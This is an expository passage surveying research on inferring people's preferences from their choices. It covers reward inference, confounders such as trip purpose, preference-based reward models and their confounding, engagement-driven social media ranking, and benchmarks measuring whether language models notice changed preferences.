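| Inferred reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied behaviour, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copied behaviour, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Inferring the decision-maker's reward function worked better than copying their behaviour only when the method was trained on their behaviour in several environments. With only one environment, it worked worse.

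In a second test, with 100 mazes to choose from, the program did as well with 20 demonstrations when it picked the most informative mazes as it did with 100 when it took them in turn. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze the simulated decision-maker wanders at random, which shows that all the other squares are worth the same to it. Similarly, an assistant can learn something from what a traveller does when none of her usual hotels has a room.

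### What past choices can rule out

Even a correct reward function isn't enough to predict behaviour if the person has different beliefs about the new situation. A commuter who hasn't heard about the new bus route will wait at the old stop. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict without knowing these beliefs. They write about AI systems, but their mathematics applies to any decision-maker that satisfies three assumptions:

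- It chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own beliefs.
- In the environment where the observer has watched it, its beliefs about the effects of each option are correct. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- The observer can see how good the results were, and has data on every option.

Suppose a woman travels to the airport by train or taxi and cares only about arriving on time. Roadworks are about to make traffic heavy every day. In a case this simple, an observer can be sure that she won't take the taxi exactly when

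P(heavy traffic and on time, by train) + P(heavy traffic and late, by taxi) > 1

If traffic was already heavy on 90% of days, and on those days the train was always on time and the taxi was late 70% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.63 = 1.53, so the observer can rule out the taxi. If traffic was heavy on only 30% of days, with everything else the same, the sum is 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51, and the observer can't rule out the taxi.

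This is because the data contain nothing about what heavy traffic would have done on the other 70% of days. Perhaps traffic used to be heavy only during storms, and she believes the storms, rather than the traffic, delayed the taxis. Neither probability in the sum can exceed the share of days with heavy traffic, so the observer can't rule anything out unless the new condition already held more than half the time.

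Data from several environments narrow the range of possible behaviour. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can't rule out any option if the observer knows only that something about the traffic will change, and not how.

These limits apply to an observer who assumes nothing about how traffic works. Most people would rightly expect roadworks to delay a taxi, and Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about causes make behaviour more predictable. But their first two assumptions are hard for people to meet, because people often misjudge how long a journey takes. Bellot and colleagues also derive weaker predictions for decision-makers whose beliefs and choices are only approximately right.

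### How well predictions about people carry over

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 54 people's views about health care, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules on what may be built where). Each person filled in questionnaires and explained their views to a chatbot, which recorded 8 to 20 questions and answers. The models then answered 1,742 questions about these people. Some were about current beliefs, such as whether more reliable technology would make a person favour cameras. Others were about how a person's views would change, such as how much they would support cameras if the footage was kept for only two days. Answers of this second kind counted as correct if they were within two points of the person's own rating on a scale from 1 to 10, or within one point on a scale from 1 to 5.

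| Basis of the prediction | Current beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best language-model system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 84.8% | 85.7% |

When predicting people's current beliefs, the best systems closed 62% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people as well as they agree with themselves. They closed only 38% when predicting updates, which are what people say they would think under a new policy. These percentages are rough because the self-agreement figures come from just 13 people. People may also react differently to a real policy than they say they would.

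The models' main mistake in predicting updates was failing to recognise when people would change their minds. On health care, GPT-4o was right 49% of the time about whether a person's view would change, but 89% of the time about the direction of a change.

Longer interviews didn't reliably solve this. When Li and colleagues gave models all of a person's answers instead of five, accuracy on current beliefs rose by 5.2 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Accuracy on updates changed by no more than a point, and the length of the interview made no difference to it in 43% of the combinations of person and topic. Accuracy seemed to depend on whether the model had the few answers that contained the person's decisive reasons.

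An interview on one topic was also nearly useless for another. GPT-4o achieved these results:

| Information about the person | Current beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| The person's interview on a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |

When given an interview on the wrong topic, GPT-4o did worse than it would have done by always giving the most common answer. Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant material, but they can't infer someone's opinion on zoning from a conversation about cameras if it contains no information about that opinion. A lack of relevant information is probably also why Peng and colleagues' digital twins gained so little from 500 earlier answers.

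Shopping histories carry over better when the products are similar. In *MemoryCD*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used years of Amazon reviews to predict how many stars real customers would give home and kitchen products. Without any history, GPT-5 was off by 0.43 stars on average. With the customer's reviews of electronics, it was off by 0.30, while reviews of books hardly helped. In a separate test, given the customer's earlier reviews of home and kitchen products, it was off by 0.26.

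Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge electronics and kitchen equipment by similar standards, such as durability and brand. This is plausible, because if GPT-5 had learned only how generous each customer was with stars, book reviews should have helped too. Instead, adding reviews of books and personal care products to those of electronics increased its average error in predicting ratings from 0.30 to 0.35. Yet GPT-5 ranked products best when it had all three histories, so the same extra information can help with one task and hinder another.

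### When a simple model transfers better

A model that predicts beyond its data needs some assumption about how new choices relate to old ones. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared models that contain such assumptions with general-purpose machine learning. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers, who had stated what guaranteed sum of money they considered as good as a given lottery.

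The main economic models were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory. Expected utility has one adjustable number, which describes a person's attitude to risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, and accounts for people treating losses differently from gains and giving probabilities too much or too little weight. The machine-learning methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies most on similar past cases.

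When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small, as prospect theory's error was on average only 6% larger than the forest's. They then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another. To make the results comparable, they divided each error by the smallest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to the new group directly. A score of 1 is therefore about as good as possible:

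| Model | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

At its best the forest transferred as well as prospect theory, but its worst failures were much worse.

Andrews and colleagues tested whether the forest had learned quirks of one group of people, using 30 groups from different countries who had valued almost exactly the same lotteries. Among these groups, the models' errors were practically the same, so the forest had trouble with new lotteries rather than new people.

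Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained only on this lottery predicts $3 for every other lottery, including one that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise. Nobody would sell a guaranteed $10 or more for $3. An expected utility model fitted to the same single valuation predicts just under $11 for the second lottery.

These models predict the typical answer in a group, so the results don't establish that prospect theory would transfer as well for one person. The gap between the models narrowed when Andrews and colleagues fitted them to three groups instead of one, which suggests that varied data can partly replace good assumptions. An assistant learning from forty nearly identical bookings has little variety in its data, so it depends more on its assumptions.

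### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

An assistant can also apply a preference in situations where it doesn't hold. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should ask before acting and how much it should explain. They based four simulated users on characters from two television comedies and gave each user 14 such preferences at work and 14 in private life. The assistants interacted with each user in 99 sessions over four simulated months. The users never stated their preferences directly but reacted to what the assistant did.

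The researchers combined four language models with four kinds of memory. Three systems searched a store of past messages or notes, and the fourth kept a file of notes that the model read in full. The last column below covers only preferences that differed between work and private life, and counts a success only when the assistant was right in both:

| Memory | Right setting chosen | Right in both contexts |
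|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% |
| Search, three systems | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% |
| File of notes | 59.2% | 14.4% |
| Researchers supply the right setting | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The search systems generalised too little. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All three systems had stored the objection, but their searches didn't find it, and the assistant chose to keep contacting the user unprompted. In a sample of decisions, a relevant preference reached the model in 7 of 334 cases with search and 60 of 111 with the file.

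The file helped overall but led the assistant to generalise too much. For 26.9% of the preferences that differed between contexts, the assistant applied the setting from one context in the other. One user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time in private matters. In the file, this became a general rule and a later correction at work became a narrow exception, so the assistant usually kept handling one task at a time at work too.

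The drop from 21.8% to 14.4% is weak evidence by itself, since only 18 preferences differed between contexts and two of the four models account for nearly all of the drop. The cases where a model carried a setting over are more convincing, because the notes show how the mistake arose.

Assuming that a preference carries over can still be a sensible first guess. Of the 56 combinations of user and preference, 38 had the same setting in both contexts. An assistant that knew a setting in one context and always used it in the other would be right 68% of the time, compared with about 45% for random guessing. These users were characters from a comedy, and real people may be more or less consistent. The assistant should drop the guess once the user corrects it.

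The pattern of an assistant's mistakes can show whether it generalises too little or too much from what it has learned about a person. It generalises too little if it keeps treating a traveller like an average customer despite what she has told it, and too much if it gives her on holiday exactly what she chose on business trips. Recording the context of each choice helps to prevent overgeneralising, but the record may leave out the circumstance that explains the choice.

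## When something unrecorded drives the choice

A confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the situation a person is in and the choice they make there. For example, the purpose of a trip can affect where and when a traveller goes, and so which hotels are on her list. It can also affect which hotel she books, because her employer's price limit applies only to work trips.

### The same traveller at work and on holiday

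Suppose the traveller makes 120 trips. On ten of the work trips her employer makes an exception and she books a better hotel.

| Purpose | Trips | Budget hotel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Leisure | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All trips | 120 | 94 | 78% |

If the purpose is missing from the record, the assistant has only the last row. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the 78% share implies that she values a budget hotel 1.3 more than a better one. On leisure trips, when she chooses freely, she books a budget hotel 20% of the time, which implies she values it 1.4 less.

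More data of the same kind doesn't help. With 120 trips, the usual 95% margin of error puts the overall share between 71% and 86%. With 1,200 trips in the same mix, the range narrows to 76–81%, still far from 20%. The 78% also depends on how many trips of each kind she makes. If she changed jobs and made 50 of each, it would fall to 55% without any change in her taste.

Recording the purpose of each trip solves the problem, as long as some of the trips were for leisure. From her 20 leisure trips alone, the assistant can estimate her free choice at between 8% and 42%. That range is wide but entirely below half, so these 20 labelled trips are more useful than 1,200 unlabelled ones. If she had travelled only for work, the assistant would learn from the labels only that it has no data on her free choices, which is still useful to know before it books a holiday.

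Random error is a different problem. If the traveller sometimes taps the wrong hotel by accident, the mistakes average out over many trips or make her look less consistent than she is. A bias, such as the pantry owner's weakness for crisps, is also different because it lies in how someone decides, and the traveller decides sensibly on every trip.

### What the record usually leaves out

Constraints are the simplest case. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review how researchers infer travellers' preferences from their routes and daily schedules. They warn that a flexible reward function can fit the effects of unavailable options and congestion as if they were preferences, much as the Google Maps model did with an error in the map. Suppose a father drives to work along a slow road because he drops his daughter off at a nursery there. A model with no data on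 the nursery can still fit his route perfectly by giving the road a bonus, but it would then recommend the road even on a Sunday, when the nursery is closed. Analysts also don't observe which routes a driver considered, so a road he has never heard of can look like one he dislikes.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to detect. Suppose a woman wants only to reach the airport on time. Trains are punctual 85% of the time and taxis 80%, but she forgets half of the taxis' delays, so she thinks taxis are punctual 90% of the time and takes them. An observer who sees only her choices might conclude that she likes taxis, or that taxis in her city really are more punctual.

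Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that more choices can't settle this kind of question. In their model, a person repeatedly picks one of several options, learns from the results and misperceives some of them. Let μ be how often an option really succeeds, u the chance that the person perceives a success as a success, and v the chance that the person perceives a failure as a success. The person then behaves exactly like someone with accurate perception in a world where the option succeeds at the rate

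uμ + v(1 − μ)

For the taxis, this is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. In simulations, programs given up to 800 choices per person identified the biased people correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. An observer who also knew how each choice had turned out could tell the two kinds of people apart. Collecting more taxi bookings would therefore not help, but recording arrival times would.

Biechy and colleagues assume that u and v are the same for every option. This assumption is fairly harmless for preference inference, because the best option still looks best to the person as long as u is larger than v. In the taxi example, however, the woman forgets only the taxis' delays, and this misperception does reverse the order of the options. The same proof covers this case.

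Habits can outlast the circumstances that created them. A man might stay with one hotel chain because a former employer had a contract with it. If the contract ended before the assistant's records begin, his loyalty looks like a strong preference, although he has never compared the alternatives and might happily switch. Tran and colleagues point out that habits can also violate the assumption in Markov models that the next choice depends only on the present state.

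Social pressure often affects both where people go and what they choose there. Suppose a woman who prefers noodles goes to a steakhouse whenever her boss joins her for dinner. The boss decides which part of town they meet in, and she picks a restaurant that the boss will like. An assistant that doesn't record who she ate with might infer that she prefers steak and book a steakhouse for her birthday.

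The options the assistant shows can also distort the record. Suppose the traveller is in a hurry half the time and takes the first hotel listed. The rest of the time she chooses carefully, and books a budget hotel in 20% of those cases.

| Top of the list | Books a budget hotel |
|---|---|
| Budget hotel | 60% |
| Better hotel | 10% |

An assistant that guesses a traveller likes budget hotels will list them first, observe that she books them 60% of the time, and treat its guess as confirmed. If it had started with the opposite guess, it would have found equally good evidence for that one. This can happen even if her preferences never change, though a system may also change them over time.

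### When a user's aim shapes both the prompt and the rating

Developers of language models face the same problem on a much larger scale. They often train a reward model on comparisons, in which a user types a prompt, reads two answers and picks the better one. The reward model then has to predict which answers people would prefer in cases it has never encountered. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a question about cause and effect. They want to know what a person would choose if someone gave that person a particular prompt and pair of answers. Ordinary comparison data can answer this under three assumptions:

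- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one the person would make whenever given that prompt and those answers.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing unrecorded influences both which texts a person gets and which answer the person picks.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of occurring.

In symbols, the assumptions guarantee that

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

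where L is 1 if the person prefers answer y to answer y′, and 0 otherwise. The left side is the share of people who would prefer y if everyone had to judge the same prompt x and the same two answers. The right side is the share among those who actually came across them.

Positivity can't hold in practice for whole texts, because there are too many possible prompts and answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore make the weaker assumption that people judge texts by a limited number of features, such as tone, length and truthfulness, and that every combination of these features occurs somewhere in the data. If users differ in ways that matter, every combination has to occur for each kind of user, a condition called overlap.

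Unconfoundedness fails easily because users write their own prompts. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get. A reward model without information about who is asking could learn that jargon suits niche medical questions. A patient who asked such a question about her own diagnosis might then get an answer she couldn't follow.

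Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much damage this does with a well-known public dataset. In one half of it, raters judged answers to ordinary requests by how helpful they were. In the other half, they judged answers to provocative prompts by how harmless they were. Other researchers had since added artificial ratings, so that every pair of answers had a verdict under both aims. The reward models received each rater's aim but not the type of prompt. The experiment varied how often the two matched in the training data, from 50%, where they are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original dataset. Guessing would score 50%:

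| Training prompts that match the aim | Matched test prompts, basic model | Matched, adversarial model | Mismatched test prompts, basic model | Mismatched, adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 67.9% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

As the confounding got worse, accuracy on matched prompts rose slightly while accuracy on mismatched ones fell almost to chance. A developer who tested only on the usual kind of data would have thought the reward model was improving.

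The adversarial model is trained to counteract the confounding. It first turns each prompt and answer into a numerical summary. A second network learns to predict the rater's aim from the summary, and training penalises the model when the prediction is right. This pushes the model to drop information that is merely correlated with the aim. The model gained almost five points on mismatched prompts when 80% of the training prompts matched, but nothing when all of them did. Better training can make better use of the overlap in the data, but it can't make up for missing overlap. Real data would probably be harder still, because developers seldom know each user's aim.

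Overlap can also exist but be too small. In a second experiment, an artificial rater gave three times as much weight to following instructions as to truthfulness. The two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 in the dataset used. If the scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.9, only about 14% of pairs contain one answer that is more truthful and another that follows instructions better. These pairs show how the rater trades one quality against the other. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on such pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%.

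### Robots that learned from correlated features

A few points of lost accuracy may seem minor, but the damage can be much greater when a machine acts on a mistaken reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this with simulated robots. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward function, trained a new reward function on them, and then trained a robot to maximise it:

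| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed was not part of the true reward, but it was slightly correlated with success in the training data. Tien and colleagues call such features distractors, and the robot did much better after they removed all of them. In the feeding task, the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head, because few training examples showed the spoon there. Testing the reward function on more comparisons of the same kind couldn't reveal these errors.

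Hiding a feature that mattered was worse. In another version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when its learned reward function included information about the food. Without that information, it succeeded 4% of the time, bringing the spoon close to the mouth but spilling the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food. A machine may therefore need a fact to interpret people's choices even if it doesn't need that fact to do the task.

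More recently, researchers have tried collecting the reason for each choice as well. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of someone who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the choices could equally reflect a preference for red, and more choices of the same kind would not settle the question. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", their program separates the features related to that reason from the rest and trains the reward function to fit the choice using the related ones. In simulated tests with the colours swapped or other conditions changed, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of competing methods.

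### Engagement and the two selves

Social media is the leading real-world example. Platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. They have extensive records of what people do but much less information about whether people are glad they did it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform can go wrong even if it cares only about its users' welfare. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post tempts the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four main quantities:

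- v, the average value of a post to the reflective self;
- W, the value of what the user could otherwise do in that time;
- q, the probability after each post that the reflective self still wants more;
- p, the probability that a post tempts the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness.

The reflective self gets something out of the first 1/(1 − q) posts on average. The user then stays for another p/(1 − p) posts, gains nothing from them, and loses W on each. This gives

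session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1. With q = 9/10 and p = 0, the average session lasts 10 posts and is worth 10 to the user. With q = 5/6 and p = 4/5, it also lasts 10 posts but is worth only 2. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length. Now suppose q stays at 5/6 and the platform can vary only how moreish its posts are:

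| Moreishness p | Posts per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 5 |
| 4/5 | 10 | 2 |
| 6/7 | 12 | 0 |
| Above 6/7 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that maximised session length would choose a moreishness of 6/7, where the user gets nothing out of the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length always has this result when only moreishness varies. Just beyond that point the user quits, so engagement can climb steadily and then drop to zero.

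Engagement isn't always misleading, because session length and utility rise together when the platform makes its posts better instead of more tempting. The paper compares the platform to a party host, who can keep refilling the salad bowl but should be careful about refilling the crisps.

The impulsive self is a bias in the person, and the platform adds confounding. A post's moreishness affects both whether an engagement-based ranking selects it and how long the user stays, but the platform doesn't record moreishness. The model also rests on the normative assumption that the reflective self's wants are the real ones.

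### What users say about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users whether they wanted what the ranking algorithm gave them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. For each one they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each person rated tweets from both feeds in a random order, so neither feed benefited from coming first. The table gives the engagement-based feed's average minus that of the chronological feed, in standard deviations:

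| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. By that measure, users prefer it. When asked, they report only a slight preference for it overall, and they prefer the chronological feed for politics. These differences in stated preference are small, so engagement is an imperfect guide to what users say they want rather than the opposite of it.

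Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offer a possible explanation. They compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated moderately with the users' own values, at 0.30 on average. The values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values.

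Replies may be part of the reason, because people often reply in order to object. Among Democrats, the values in posts they liked correlated at 0.25 with their own, compared with −0.07 for posts they replied to. Among Republicans, the figures were 0.22 and 0.06. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An angry reply could therefore lead the algorithm to show the person who wrote it more posts of the same kind, which would provoke more replies. The evidence for this loop is thin, because the data on individual reactions came from only 149 people and included few replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

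Stated preferences can be confounded too. Survey answers may depend on what people think the researcher wants to hear, or on how tired they are after rating twenty tweets. Someone who enjoys angry posts about politicians she dislikes may not want to admit it, and enough such answers could produce the −0.18 for political tweets. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference, the selection became less angry and less partisan, largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

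The match between people's stated values and the accounts they follow suggests that their survey answers aren't just for show. But follow lists are public, so people may choose whom to follow partly for an audience. Agreement between words and actions is weak evidence when the same pressure affects both. If the traveller's employer can read her hotel reviews, she may both book budget hotels and praise them to impress her employer.

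### What each remedy assumes

No remedy works against every kind of confounder, because each depends on a different assumption:

| Remedy | Main assumption | Where it fails for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise what she sees | She responds to a random list as she would to any other | The employer's limit still applies |
| Ask her | She knows her reasons and gives them honestly | Her employer may read the answer |
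| Record the context | The record includes the factor that matters, and that factor varies | All her trips may be for work |
| Model her beliefs | The model of how she forms them is right | Wrong beliefs can look like tastes |

Randomising works well against distortions that the system itself causes. Suppose the hurried traveller's assistant shuffles its list of hotels. When a better hotel is at the top, she books a budget hotel 10% of the time. When a budget hotel is at the top, she books a better one 40% of the time. She passes over the top hotel only when she isn't in a hurry, so 10 / (10 + 40) correctly gives 20% as the share of the time she prefers a budget hotel. This calculation assumes that being in a hurry has nothing to do with which hotel she wants. Shuffling also means she will sometimes take a worse hotel because it happened to be at the top.

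For language models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's gold standard is to assign prompts and answers at random to a representative group of people. This breaks the link between a user's aims and the prompts that user rates, but it assumes that people judge a stranger's question as carefully as their own.

Asking the person is quick and can reveal a factor that nobody thought to record, such as the employer's limit. The woman who takes taxis would sincerely answer that they are more punctual. Her answer is false but still useful, because the assistant can compare her belief with the arrival times.

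Recording context requires someone to guess in advance which circumstances matter. Sometimes existing data is a good substitute. For instance, the card used to pay for a hotel usually shows whether the trip is for work. Tran and colleagues recommend representing the feasible options and the errors in the data explicitly, so that the reward function doesn't have to account for them. In the nursery example, this would mean adding the morning stop as a fixed requirement before estimating which roads the father likes.

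Modelling beliefs is the most demanding remedy, because behaviour alone may not show whether the model is right. Biechy and colleagues propose testing people by making their chosen option fail repeatedly. Someone who perceives the failures correctly gives up on the option, while someone with strong confirmation bias explains them away and carries on. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell the two apart reliably. But the test can miss simpler misperceptions that don't depend on the person's existing beliefs. Biechy and colleagues also consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and say that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

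They recommend showing people evidence they can verify, in low-stakes settings they have consented to. An assistant could show the woman who takes taxis the real arrival times of trains and taxis. If she switched to the train, her mistaken belief probably explained her earlier choices. If she kept taking taxis, the assistant should look for another reason, such as heavy luggage.

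## Preferences that change, and preferences the system changes

A record of someone's choices can mislead an assistant simply because it is old. Suppose the traveller, spending her own money, used to book quiet hotels but has booked central ones for the past month. Her bookings would look the same in each of these cases:

| What happened | What her older bookings are still good for |
|---|---|
| Noise: she likes quiet as much as ever, and the central hotels were chance | Everything they were good for before |
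| A change of situation: this month's trips were to conferences in city centres | Predicting her choices once the conferences are over |
| Learning: she had never stayed in a centre, tried it and found she likes it | Not much, because she made those choices without knowing this |
| A real change: since her children left home, she wants to be among people | Not much, even though they were right for her at the time |

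### Telling noise from change

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who took part in three to five sessions, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Depending on the pair, people went against their own usual answer 6–20% of the time.

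Keswani and colleagues argue that these changes aren't just random noise, partly because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. But noise would produce the same pattern. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, someone goes against their usual answer 5% of the time when the options differ by 3 in utility, and 27% of the time when they differ by 1, even though their preferences stay the same.

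A better test is to compare answers given different lengths of time apart. If noise is constant, two answers will differ equally often whether they are a day or a month apart, but if preferences undergo lasting change, the answers will differ more often as the gap grows. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was only −0.12. For the 153 least consistent people, they also trained a model on one session and tested it on later answers. In three of four such tests, errors increased with the time since the training session. This is some evidence of real change, but people who paid less attention in later sessions would also have become harder to predict.

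Other participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. An assistant should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but choices alone don't show which it is. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

### Why old data lose value

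Preference drift is change over time in what a person wants. Suppose the extra amount that the traveller would pay for a quiet room drifts up or down at random, with a variance of 10 per week, so that it typically moves by about 3 euros. Each week, one of her choices gives the assistant a reading of this amount with an error variance of 100, or typically 10 euros. The weekly drift variance is then a tenth of the observation noise. The best way to update is

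new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

where K = P / (P + 100) and P is the variance of the assistant's error just before the reading. If the old estimate is 20 euros and the reading is 30, K determines how far the assistant moves towards 30.

Each reading reduces the error variance to (1 − K)P, and a week of drift then adds 10. After a few months the two effects balance:

(1 − K)P + 10 = P

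The solution is P = 37 and K = 0.27, so the assistant moves its estimate from 20 to 22.7 euros. The variance left after each reading is 27, which gives a typical error of 5.2 euros. The average of n fresh readings would have a variance of 100/n, so the assistant is never more certain than it would be from about four fresh readings, however long its history. If the traveller's preference didn't drift, a year of weekly readings would reduce the typical error to 1.4 euros.

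Under this rule, the newest reading has a weight of 0.27, last week's 0.20 and the one before that 0.14. All the readings that are at least ten weeks old have a combined weight of 0.04. The right weights depend on how fast the preference drifts:

| Weekly drift variance ÷ noise variance | Weight on the newest reading | Certainty, in fresh readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
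| 1 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

An assistant can estimate the ratio from the record. In the example, the difference between two readings has a variance of 210 if they are a week apart and 460 if half a year apart. With noise alone, it would be 200 in both cases.

The model assumes that preferences change in many small steps. If the traveller's preference jumps because her life has changed, the estimate closes only 27% of the remaining gap each week, so more than a quarter of the original gap remains after four weeks. An assistant with information about the event could react at once, provided that such events do change what people want.

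### How often events change everyday preferences

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tracked the preferences of 160 people in seven surveys over 13 weeks. The participants rated 52 everyday preferences, on topics such as spicy food and crowds, on a seven-point scale. They also named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated the same six again in the next survey. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

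Participants rated all six preferences both times for 470 events that had happened or were under way. For 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This share depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 46% with a threshold of two points and 7% with a threshold of four.

These figures don't show that the events caused the shifts, because ratings also move without an event. Li and colleagues don't report how much they do, and they excluded delayed and cancelled events, which would have been a natural comparison. Chance alone would produce the 17.5% if each rating had about a 13% probability of moving three points or more. That probability would require a typical error of roughly 1.2 points per rating, which is not implausible for a single survey question.

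Large moves clustered a little. The events that counted had 2.6 large moves on average, compared with about 2.2 expected if the moves were independent. Some experiences may really have changed people, or some participants may have answered carelessly. The data are public, so other researchers can make the missing comparison. However, 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40.

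### Can language models notice that a preference has changed?

The same team used these estimates to build a test for language models. A program generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally, a life event changes several of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the new preferences. For example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct advice. The model later has to choose the reply that best suits the user from five options. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

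The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly. On average, outdated preferences made up 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with an expected 25%. Searching the history for relevant passages lowered accuracy further in every model tested, because a conversation about an event such as a promotion doesn't mention the preferences that the event will change.

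None of these 25 models was among the newest by November 2026. Li and colleagues also gave 200 of the questions to two newer ones:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

A shorter history didn't help either model, but stating the change outright raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points. So the models had trouble inferring the new preference from the event, not only finding the event in a long history.

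There is weaker evidence that change is the main difficulty. The 25 models averaged 27.9% on preferences that had stayed the same and 25.1% on those that had changed, a gap of only 2.7 points before rounding. They did badly on both, partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without the history. This filter removed nine in ten candidate questions and explains how ten of the models could score below the 20% expected from guessing.

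The outdated option's share of wrong answers also depended on which language model wrote the conversations. It was 38% in conversations by OpenAI's o3, but about 26% in those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% in those by Gemini 3 Flash, which supplied more than half of the questions. The gap between unchanged and changed preferences was larger, at 5.7 points, in a version with shorter histories.

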